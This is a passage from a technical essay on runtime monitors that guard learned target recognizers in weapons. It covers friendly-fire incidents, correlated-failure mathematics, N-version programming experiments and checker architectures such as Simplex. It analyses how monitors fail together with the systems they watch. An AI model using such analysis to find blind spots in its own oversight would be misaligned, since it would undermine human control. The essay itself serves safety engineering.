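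Because of that belief, the operators acted as if *a* in the calculation above were small, although the ship's own fault had pushed it towards 1, where a missing reply gives no information about whether a track is hostile. The fault's location also made things worse. ZG710's transponder failure affected only that aircraft, but a fault in the equipment that receives or displays the replies can affect every friendly aircraft in range at once. The Gettysburg's crew misidentified at least two within about a minute. They also targeted a third but didn't fire.

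There was plenty of evidence that the jets were friendly. The investigators referred to "multiple data points", and the public accounts allow a partial reconstruction:

- The aircraft had orders to return to the carrier, and the first jet was on its approach to land. But the Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strikes, didn't understand the return plan well, and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.
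- As the ship was firing, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had labelled a cruise missile.
- Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The last two came too late to help the first crew, but possibly in time to help the second. The return plan had been available for hours. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

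Official accounts differ in how much weight they give the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a crew that didn't challenge its own decisions forcefully enough. It doesn't mention IFF. The full investigation lists the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances, but still calls the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". These explanations are compatible, because the faults left the jets unidentified and the people who could have identified them by other means didn't. A Navy officer later told reporters that an IFF software problem found after the incident extended well beyond cruisers. A second ship checking the same tracks could therefore have had the same fault.

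### Crews who share the machine's picture

The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, but they were hardly an independent monitor. They saw a missile symbol and an IFF result that had already been used to produce that symbol. Without a wider air picture, they had little basis for a different opinion. A more careful crew might have waited, which would probably have saved the Tornado, but only by giving new radar data time to arrive.

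The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, because largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. It also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft couldn't reliably exchange and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". This limits what more operator control can achieve, because operators will overrule the computer only if they have a reason to disagree with it.

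On the Gettysburg, people had those reasons but didn't act on them in time. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so the people who held the missing information had little practice passing it to those about to fire. A human check needs a current list of what is broken and a fast way to stop the engagement, as well as its own evidence.

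The same applies to an operator who supervises a weapon with a learned recognizer. If the weapon sends a picture of the dusty bus labeled "military truck, 0.98", the operator sees the same blurred windows that the recognizer had to work from, plus a high confidence score that makes the operator more likely to agree. A map of bus routes or a report from someone on the road would give the operator a better chance of catching the mistake.

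### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is public about two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM, the US military command for the region (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected and survived, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relied on that March statement for its entry on the three jets.

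On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributes the loss of the jet to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot is in good condition and a full investigation is under way. It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

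These official statements don't explain how anyone identified the jets or whether an identification check failed, so the table leaves those cells open.

| Incident | In the recognizer's place | Check | Shared cause | Independent evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado ZG710, March 2003 | Patriot's programmed criteria, accepted by the crew | IFF query | A silent transponder counted towards "hostile" and also made the check pass | Published return procedure; later flight path; wider air picture, which the battery lacked |
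| F/A-18s near USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Watch team using the ship's displays | IFF and Link 16 | Faults left the jets "unknown", and the team believed both systems worked | Return plan; friendly track markings seen elsewhere in the group; voice calls, probably too late for the first jet |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026 | Kuwaiti air defences, details not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
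| F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026 | Another US aircraft, details not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

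## Estimating how often both fail together

An engineer who has traced the shared causes knows that dust could make the recognizer and the monitor fail together, but not how often it will. Testing the two components separately and multiplying their error rates gives the right answer only if their errors are statistically independent, and when the components share a camera, their errors can be far from independent.

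### A formula for the joint failure rate

For each encounter between the weapon and a protected object, let *X* be 1 if the recognizer makes a false target call and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Y* be 1 if the monitor would let such a call through and 0 if it would stop it. In most encounters the recognizer makes no false call, so a tester has to feed the monitor one to determine *Y*. Let *p*₁ be the share of encounters in which *X* is 1, *p*₂ the share in which *Y* is 1, and *J* the joint failure rate, which is the share in which both are 1.

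The covariance of *X* and *Y* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use the same formula for the probability that two language models both accept a false statement. The term *p*₁*p*₂ is what that probability would be if the models' errors were independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlated errors.

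There is also an upper limit. Both components can't fail together more often than either one fails, so

*J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

Coverage, the share of the recognizer's false target calls that the monitor catches, is 1 − *J*/*p*₁, where *J* is the probability that both fail together and *p*₁ is the recognizer's error rate. If the recognizer errs less often than the monitor, *J* can be as high as *p*₁. At that limit, coverage is zero and the monitor misses every false target call, even if its own error rate is low.

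### Clear air and dust

The numbers in this example are invented. The weapon encounters protected objects 10,000 times, 9,000 of them in clear air and 1,000 in dust. Within each condition, the recognizer and the monitor err independently.

| | Clear air | Dust | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| False target calls | 45 (0.5%) | 155 (15.5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Encounters in which the monitor would miss | 90 (1%) | 410 (41%) | 500 (5%) |
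| Joint failures | 0.45 | 63.55 | 64 |
| Coverage | 99% | 59% | 68% |

Someone who knows only the average failure rates multiplies 2% by 5%, expects 10 joint failures, and reports 95% coverage. There are actually 64 joint failures, and coverage is 68%.

Dust accounts for only 10% of the encounters but 78% of the false target calls, and it is also the condition in which the monitor is most likely to err. Most of the false calls that the monitor needs to stop therefore occur when it is least reliable. This happens without either component affecting the other. On a dusty image that fools the recognizer, the monitor is no more likely to err than on any other dusty image.

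Putting these figures into the formula gives a *ρ* of 0.18. A correlation of that size, which many people would call weak, accounts for 54 of the 64 joint failures because the independence term is tiny when errors are rare. *ρ* is also easy to misread because, with error rates of 2% and 5%, it can't exceed 0.62, the value at which all 200 false calls get through.

*ρ* also depends on the conditions in which the two components operate. If the same weapon is used where every encounter is dusty, the correlation drops to zero because the variation in conditions that created it is gone, but the joint failure rate rises to 636 per 10,000.

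### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The theory behind this example comes from conventional software. In the 1980s, engineers hoped that several teams could write the same program separately and let the copies outvote each other's mistakes, a technique called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what varying difficulty does to this hope. The difficulty function *θ*(*x*) gives the chance that a program fails on input *x*. If two teams work without any contact, both of their programs fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs the system will meet, this gives

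*J* = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

A variance can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, on average over all the pairs teams might produce. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 that independence predicts.

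A difference as small as 0.01 can grow when failures are rare and hard inputs are much harder than the rest. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but the assumed spread of difficulty raises the number to seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe behaviour that varies from input to input, and the all-dust case supports their doubt.

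Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, distinguishes meanings of "independent" that engineers had conflated. Two teams can work independently, and their programs can fail independently on any given input, yet the programs' failures on the next input are still dependent because nobody knows how hard that input will be. Littlewood also describes Hughes's similar model for hardware. If one of two identical emergency pumps doesn't start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

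A recognizer and a monitor aren't identical pumps, so each needs its own difficulty function. Littlewood's extension of the model to different designs replaces the variance with a covariance:

*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

For the example, the covariance adds up as follows:

0.9 × (0.005 − 0.02) × (0.01 − 0.05) + 0.1 × (0.155 − 0.02) × (0.41 − 0.05) = 0.0054

This equals the 54 joint failures per 10,000 that the multiplication left out. The two bracketed terms are both negative in clear air and both positive in dust, so their product is positive in each condition and adds to the total.

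*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) shows that the covariance can also be negative when two components use different methods, so that they fail together less often than if they were independent. If the monitor in the example instead missed 5.5% of the time in clear air and 0.5% in dust, its average would still be 5%, but joint failures would fall to about 3 per 10,000 and coverage would rise to 98%, compared with 95% under independence. A test report that gave only average error rates would not distinguish the two monitors. Littlewood thought a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but even a small positive one is an improvement on two components with the same weaknesses.

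Using this model for prediction requires knowing the difficulty function. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, consider that normally impossible for real software projects, so they derive limits from partial knowledge. For two programs written by the same method, the joint failure rate can't exceed the single-program failure rate times the difficulty of the hardest input. By the same argument, if the weapon's errors are independent within each condition, *J* is at most *p*₁ times the monitor's miss rate in its worst condition. In the example, that is 0.02 × 0.41, or 82 per 10,000, not far above the true 64. An engineer can calculate this limit without knowing how often dust will coincide with a false call.

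This calculation assumes that the two components fail independently within each condition, which may not be true. Suppose that half of the dusty encounters are in thin dust, where the recognizer errs on 1% and the monitor misses 2%, and half are in thick dust, where the figures are 30% and 80%. The averages for dust are still 15.5% and 41%, so the false calls and misses in the table don't change. But there are 121 joint failures instead of 64, and coverage is 40%. The total also exceeds the limit of 82, because the worst condition was thick dust, which nobody had measured separately. Dividing the tests by weather gives a better estimate than multiplying the overall averages, but the estimate can still be too optimistic if some cases within a category are hard for both components. It is safer to run both on the same encounters and count the joint failures directly, although this takes far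 more encounters than measuring either error rate (see "Testing the monitor independently").

### Experiments with separately written programs

The theory predicts dependent failures wherever difficulty varies, but not how many. The best-known measurement is Knight and Leveson's 1986 missile-interceptor experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests differed from program to program because a common set could have weeded out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those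 of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 that the test statistic implies for independent failures. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 0.23% of all inputs, but on 35% of the inputs on which one Irvine program failed. Anyone who relied on the 0.23% figure when choosing it to check the Irvine program would have greatly underestimated how often both would fail together.

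Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on each of those 37 inputs. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

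Supporters of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their arguments at length. The critics called the programming process casual and the 200 acceptance tests far too few, and thought the six-page specification left little room for different solutions. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own flight-control experiment, the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

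The reply's best point is that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same inputs. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for the flight-control programs, so nobody could check whether they failed independently. Knight and Leveson also note that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since analysed 20 programs from four universities and rejected independence too.

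That seems to settle the question of independence, but not the size of the effect. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) suggests that the launch task could be close to a worst case. The task combines many intermediate results with a logical OR, so a wrong "false" changes the output only when every other value is false. As a result, both programs' errors tend to appear on the same few inputs. Bishop's analysis indicates that this masking alone could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. Results differed for other tasks and development processes. Voting among three programs cut failures about fourfold in the NASA experiment and at least thirteenfold in a later flight-control experiment with stricter development and testing.

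Bishop also reports pairs of faults that never caused failures together. In two reactor-protection programs, one faulty function could only err by giving a 1 and its counterpart could only err by giving a 0, so at least one of them was right on every input. A monitor might achieve something similar if it erred in dust only by blocking. It would then miss nothing there, but it would produce many false inhibitions.

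The 2026 repetition used AI coding agents, so the objection about student programmers doesn't apply, though the task was the same. Ron and colleagues counted 429 joint failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. That ratio is lower than Knight and Leveson's factor of ten, but one very poor program raised the expected count. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlap between its failures and those of other programs accounts for about 85 of the 115. Among the Rust programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 5 expected under independence.

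Using a different coding agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of the 52 written by the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 written by different systems. This fits the difficulty models. It is still an open question how much benefit to expect from diversity in a new system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diversity helps but no agreement on how much.

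### What a lower correlation is worth

Researchers can test the formula more directly with learned models, because they can run many of them on the same labelled questions. In Gorbett and colleagues' language-model study, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation by more than a quarter with one type of classifier, but barely reduced shared errors.

Splitting the total into the formula's two terms shows why. Gorbett and colleagues did this for the three families that had several models each:

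| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independence, *p*₁*p*₂ | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Shared errors | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Each model wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false statements, so two models would often have been wrong together even if their errors had been uncorrelated. The rate of shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the models' families are a poor guide to the rate for any particular pair.

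Diversity can matter more in a weapon than it does for the language models, because a usable recognizer has to be wrong much less often than a fifth of the time, and the correlation term then dominates. With the error rates from the dust example, 2% and 5%, the same drop in *ρ*, from 0.36 to 0.26, would cut joint failures from 120 to 89 per 10,000, a reduction of a quarter, compared with a tenth for the language models. Whether changing the model family would lower *ρ* by as much for images of vehicles is unknown, and 89 is still about nine times the number expected if the failures were independent.

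All these calculations need correct labels. If nobody established what vehicle was in a flight recording, a bus that both components accepted as a truck looks the same as a real truck. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this for language models. They asked each pair of models about a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both, they must share an error, whichever statement is true. Suppose two models share errors on 10 of 100 such pairs of statements and both contradict themselves on 6 of the 10. Those 6 shared errors can be identified without labels, but the other 4 look like correct answers. A recognizer that has to choose a single label can't contradict itself this way, so the method would find no shared errors in the weapon's recordings unless someone redesigned the outputs.

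### The beta factor

Safety engineers who lack data on joint failures often use the beta-factor method. It assumes that a fixed share *β* of a component's failures comes from causes that also disable its partner, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two identical channels that each fail with probability *p*,

*J* ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Even a small *β* can make joint failures much more common. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the two systems fail independently, both fail once in a million times. With a *β* of 0.05, both fail about 51 times in a million, nearly always from the common causes.

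The value of *β* usually comes from tables or scoring schemes. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for safety-related electronics, lists 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. Littlewood cites an older hardware study whose authors claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. In nuclear engineering, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a common-cause failure as a failure cause plus a coupling factor, which is whatever lets that cause reach several components. Analysts score the design and calculate *β* from the scores. The paper applies this method to both software and hardware.

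For the dust example, a version of the formula that allows for two different components is

*J* ≈ *βp*₁ + (1 − *β*)*p*₁*p*₂

With a *β* of 0.05, the top of the range for programmable electronics, this gives about 20 joint failures per 10,000, less than a third of the true 64. *β* would have to be 0.28 to give 64.

No single value of *β* describes the pair, so a bigger number in the table wouldn't solve the problem. In clear air alone, or in dust alone, the errors are independent and the right *β* is zero. The 0.28 comes entirely from combining the two conditions, nine parts clear air to one part dust, so it would change with the season. A hardware table can't contain that information. It describes parts that share power supplies, heat and maintenance, but a learned recognizer can mislabel a bus because of what the image shows, even when it is in perfect working order.

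The method also assumes that *β* stays the same as the components improve, and Littlewood warned that it might not. Suppose the developers retrain the recognizer and cut its false target calls in clear air from 0.5% to 0.1%, while its performance in dust stays the same. Its overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.64%. If *β* stayed at 0.28, joint failures would fall in proportion, from 64 to about 52 per 10,000. But they stay at 64, because almost all of them happen in the dust.

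## Choosing a checking architecture

How often the monitor fails together with the recognizer depends largely on what the monitor looks at. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the general idea as surrounding an unsafe learned component with "safety nets", which can watch its inputs, its outputs or its internal state. For a target recognizer, the main options are these:

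| Monitor | What it observes | What it shares with the recognizer | What it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The recognizer's own score | Everything | Close calls between two labels | Confident errors pass |
| Out-of-distribution detector on features | The recognizer's internal values | Sensor, training data, most of the network | Inputs that produce unusual internal values | The network has discarded the telling detail |
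| Separately trained monitor | The same image | Sensor, often the training images | Kinds of degradation in its training images | Other degradation; clear images of confusing objects |
| Second recognizer | The same image, or another sensor's | Often training data and labels | Errors that only one of the two makes | Both make the same mistake |
| Simple rules | Place, time, speed, sensor health, weather | Little | Attacks outside the permitted limits | Every error inside the limits |

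### Confidence thresholds

The simplest monitor blocks any call whose score is too low. But the weapon already requires a minimum score before it proposes a target, so a monitor that applies the same limit stops nothing. A higher limit stops some calls, mostly those where two labels had similar scores. The bus with a score of 0.98 would pass almost any limit that still let the weapon attack real trucks. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on the score have shown promise at spotting unusual or corrupted images, but seem to do worse at catching the recognizer's errors.

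Other methods try to measure the same network's uncertainty more accurately. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the recognizer several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the answers vary. Ferreira and colleagues consider the available approximations either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. All the runs also use the same trained network, so if it never learned to use windows as a cue, the answers may agree and still be wrong.

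### Detectors on the recognizer's features

Rainey and colleagues' radar detector, which worked on the recognizer's internal values, missed many of the errors on real images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives one reason for such misses. Deep networks are "lazy" and learn only the features they need to separate their training classes. If a new object differs from those classes in a way that never varied in the training images, the network's internal values for it can look ordinary.

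If a recognizer can separate trucks, tanks and cars by outline alone, its training doesn't require it to learn about windows. More varied training images help, but nobody can guarantee that they vary in every way that will matter. The National Academies add that engineers can't test before deployment whether the images vary enough.

### A monitor trained on degraded images

A separate network can learn which conditions give the recognizer trouble. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a network that reads speed-limit signs. The team, mostly from the University of York, first listed conditions likely to affect the network, such as fog and a greasy lens, and wrote transformations to imitate them. Haze mixes each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

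*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*

Here *ε* is 0 in clear air and 1 when only fog is visible. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The team combined five levels of haze with five of blur to make 25 versions of a set of 4,110 small images, then measured the recognizer's accuracy on each. Accuracy was at least 70% on 15 versions, between 40% and 70% on seven, and below 40% on three. The team labelled the images in these three groups as suitable for normal driving, reduced speed and a stop, respectively. They then trained a second network to predict this label from the image.

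The monitor got 92% of the labels right, while always answering "normal" would have scored 60%. The 92% probably overstates the monitor's ability, because the test used the same kinds of haze and blur as the training. The team also shuffled the images before splitting them, so nearly every sign in the test set would also have appeared in the training set at other levels of degradation.

Because the labels reflect how well the recognizer performs, a monitor trained this way can learn to pass unfamiliar conditions that do no harm, which is an advantage over out-of-distribution detection. However, the labels describe conditions rather than individual images. In the "normal" category the recognizer may misread up to 30% of the signs, and the monitor is supposed to pass them all. For a weapon, designers would have to label each condition by its rate of false target calls and set a far stricter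 limit. Even then, a sharp image of a bus that looks like a truck would count as normal. In dust, the monitor would be useful only to the extent that real dust resembles the simulated dust. Vardal and colleagues applied haze evenly across each image, and they note that real degradation is less uniform.

### A second recognizer

With a second recognizer, the weapon attacks only if both networks classify the object as a target. Designers have to decide what counts as disagreement. If one network classifies the object as a tank and the other as a truck, both labels count as targets, but the mismatch suggests that the image is unclear. Blocking attacks in such cases may prevent some mistakes, but it also causes more false inhibitions.

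The second network can still block many correct engagements. If it recognizes 90% of real trucks, it will block roughly a tenth of the correct engagements, or fewer if the two networks find the same trucks difficult. The number of blocked engagements is therefore a misleading guide to which pair of networks to choose. Two networks with the same weaknesses look better in a test with real targets, but they are also more likely to both mistake the bus for a truck.

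Ferreira and colleagues say that, to be effective, a group of networks should have members that are good, independent and sufficiently numerous. A small munition may not have the computing power for many networks. Independence is also hard to achieve, as Nagao and Machida's tests of paired detectors showed.

A cheaper alternative is to compare the recognizer's outputs over time. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that flag an object if it flickers in and out of view between video frames, or if its size is implausible for its position. These checks catch momentary errors, but in steady dust the bus could look like a truck in every frame, and they would miss the error because the label would be consistent.

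### Simple rules

Rules can forbid attacks outside an area on the map, after a set time, or when the camera has stopped delivering fresh images. They need no training data, and engineers can specify their behavior exactly. Ferreira and colleagues consider such traditional monitors indispensable even in systems that also have learned ones.

A rule can fail if its measurement is wrong, too coarse, or unrelated to the problem. Jamming can corrupt the satellite position that a map rule relies on. A weather rule may use a district-wide report, which can miss dust raised by one vehicle on one road. A sensor-health rule would not flag the dust example, because the camera is working.

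### Three monitors on one task

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) compared three kinds of monitor for finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A rule checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within normal approach limits. An image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. A feature monitor recorded the internal values behind correct detections in training, enclosed them in boxes, and rejected detections that fell outside.

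The runway detector was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. Recalculated as shares of its wrong and right results, the monitors' performance was as follows:

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position rule | 23% | 20% |
| Image measurements | 20% | 19% |
| Recognizer's features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The monitors complemented each other well. Together they stopped 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if they had caught errors independently. So it helps to combine monitors that observe different things, but three weak monitors still let about half the errors through. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is too great for safety-critical use. Losing 39% of correct engagements might be acceptable in an attacking weapon, but the missed errors would be harder to accept.

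The team then corrupted the images with noise, fog, blur and changes in brightness. The position rule couldn't detect the corruption because the aircraft's position hadn't changed. The feature monitor stopped between 6% and 34% of the errors, depending on the corruption. It did worst under heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of the images. The image monitor caught every error under heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image.

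A medium frosted-glass blur was closest to the dust example. It nearly doubled the detector's errors, to 39% of the images, but left the image measurements mostly within their usual range. The image monitor stopped 16% of those errors, and adding the feature monitor raised this to 29%. An engineer who had tested only with noise might have thought the image monitor was very safe.

Dario and colleagues also found that 36% of the public training images fell outside the approach limits, and removed them before training. A rule about validated conditions is of limited use if the recognizer's training data don't match those conditions.

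### The case for a simple checker

Safety engineers have long dealt with complicated components by putting simple ones in charge of them. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple backup takes over when the system approaches the edge of its safe region. Engineers then have to verify only the backup and the switching logic, so the complex controller can be as sophisticated and opaque as the job requires.

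*Runtime assurance* covers designs in which a simple, verifiable component monitors and constrains a complex one during operation. Self-driving car engineers often call the complex component the *doer* and the simple one the *checker*. In the weapon, the recognizer is the doer, the monitor is the checker, and withholding the attack is usually the safe action. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such monitors where feasible, to reduce how much trust a learned component needs. They also advise designers to weigh this benefit against the added complexity and the new openings for attackers.

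Perception Simplex, a version for self-driving cars, shows how far verification can go when the question is simple enough. It guards a learned obstacle detector with a conventional program that groups the returns from a lidar. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues explain in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

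where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.3 metres, for example, the guarantee at 50 metres would cover anything at least 1.3 metres tall. Engineers can then work out the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. If the learned detector misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

### When the checker has to recognize things

This guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. That is enough for emergency braking, since a car shouldn't drive into a bus or a truck. But a weapon has to tell a bus from a truck, and the lidar program would report an object in both cases.

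Ferreira and colleagues describe the same difficulty even for cars. An emergency braking system may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser can't distinguish the two. A camera records enough detail to distinguish them, but nobody can write a usable rule based on raw pixels. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensor signals can't adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

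Without a written safety specification, the checker has to be a recognizer itself, and loses most of what would make it trustworthy. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) separates monitors that have a specification from those that have only samples. The first kind can raise an alarm when the system violates the specification, but the second has to predict whether the current input is safe, and can be wrong. The National Academies point out that even a monitor that only checks the operating conditions has this problem if it uses a learned component to look for fog.

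Simple rules can't recognize civilians, which is the strongest objection to relying on them, but they can still protect civilians. A rule that keeps the weapon away from a town protects every bus in the town, however the recognizer classifies it. The rule does not protect a bus on the open road outside town, where the weapon may attack.

Measured size falls somewhere in between. If a sensor gives the object's length reliably, a fixed rule can reject a twelve-metre bus when the permitted targets are seven-metre trucks. Engineers could verify that rule fairly thoroughly, but it wouldn't protect a minibus or a civilian truck of the same model as the military one.

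### Letting the checker use learned outputs

A simple checker also tends to intervene too often. Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. The car's learned lane detector could supply it, but safety standards normally keep unverifiable learned outputs out of the safety layer.

Synergistic Simplex relaxes this ban by letting the safety layer use a learned output, but only if the output comes from a function independent of the one being guarded. Bansal and colleagues diagram the system's functions and information flows, and call two functions independent if no path leads from either one to the other. The safety layer may not use an upstream function, which feeds the guarded one, because a single fault could then mislead both the guarded function and the safety layer. The paper also excludes functions downstream of the guarded one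 and leaves their analysis to later work.

A monitor that uses the recognizer's early layers would break this condition, because those layers are upstream of the label. A learned step that sharpens the image for both components would also break it. A separate network that identifies roads might be acceptable, as long as neither it nor the recognizer uses the other's output.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs per configuration. When they made the learned layer miss an obstacle in the car's lane, the car without a safety layer crashed every time, and both Simplex versions always stopped. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the older Simplex version completed the route in one run out of ten, and the version with lane information completed it in seven. The proof and the tests assume static obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

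For a weapon, the weak point is the word "independent". It describes the wiring and says nothing about statistical independence. In the experiment, the lane and obstacle detectors were outputs of one learned model that read the same camera and lidar. Neither used the other's result, so they met the condition, but a dirty lens could still mislead both. The paper gives the probability of a system failure when both are faulty:

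*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

Here *f*₁ is the chance that the lane fault causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. With invented values of 0.1, 1 and 0.5, the system fails 55% of the time. The failure rate would be 10% with a safety layer that did not use lane data, and 100% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither version guarantees safety when both functions fail, but a weapon's monitor may be there specifically to handle that case.

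In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer can also report the obstacle to the planner and let it propose another route instead of braking at once. In a separate simulator test, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs. The second proposal is safe because the proof assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action. A learned monitor can't guarantee this, so repeated attempts are risky. If it misses 5% of false target calls and its errors are independent from one look to the next, a weapon allowed ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting a false call through.

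### A checker that may be perfect

As the previous section showed, multiplying the two components' failure rates is usually wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a different product that is valid even when failures are dependent. Their work grew out of the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might contain no design faults.

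Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

probability of system failure ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

In Littlewood and Rushby's proof, the system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. They assume the worst case, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a complex-channel failure on a hard demand doesn't make imperfection any more or less likely. The bound is therefore the probability that the complex channel fails multiplied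 by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

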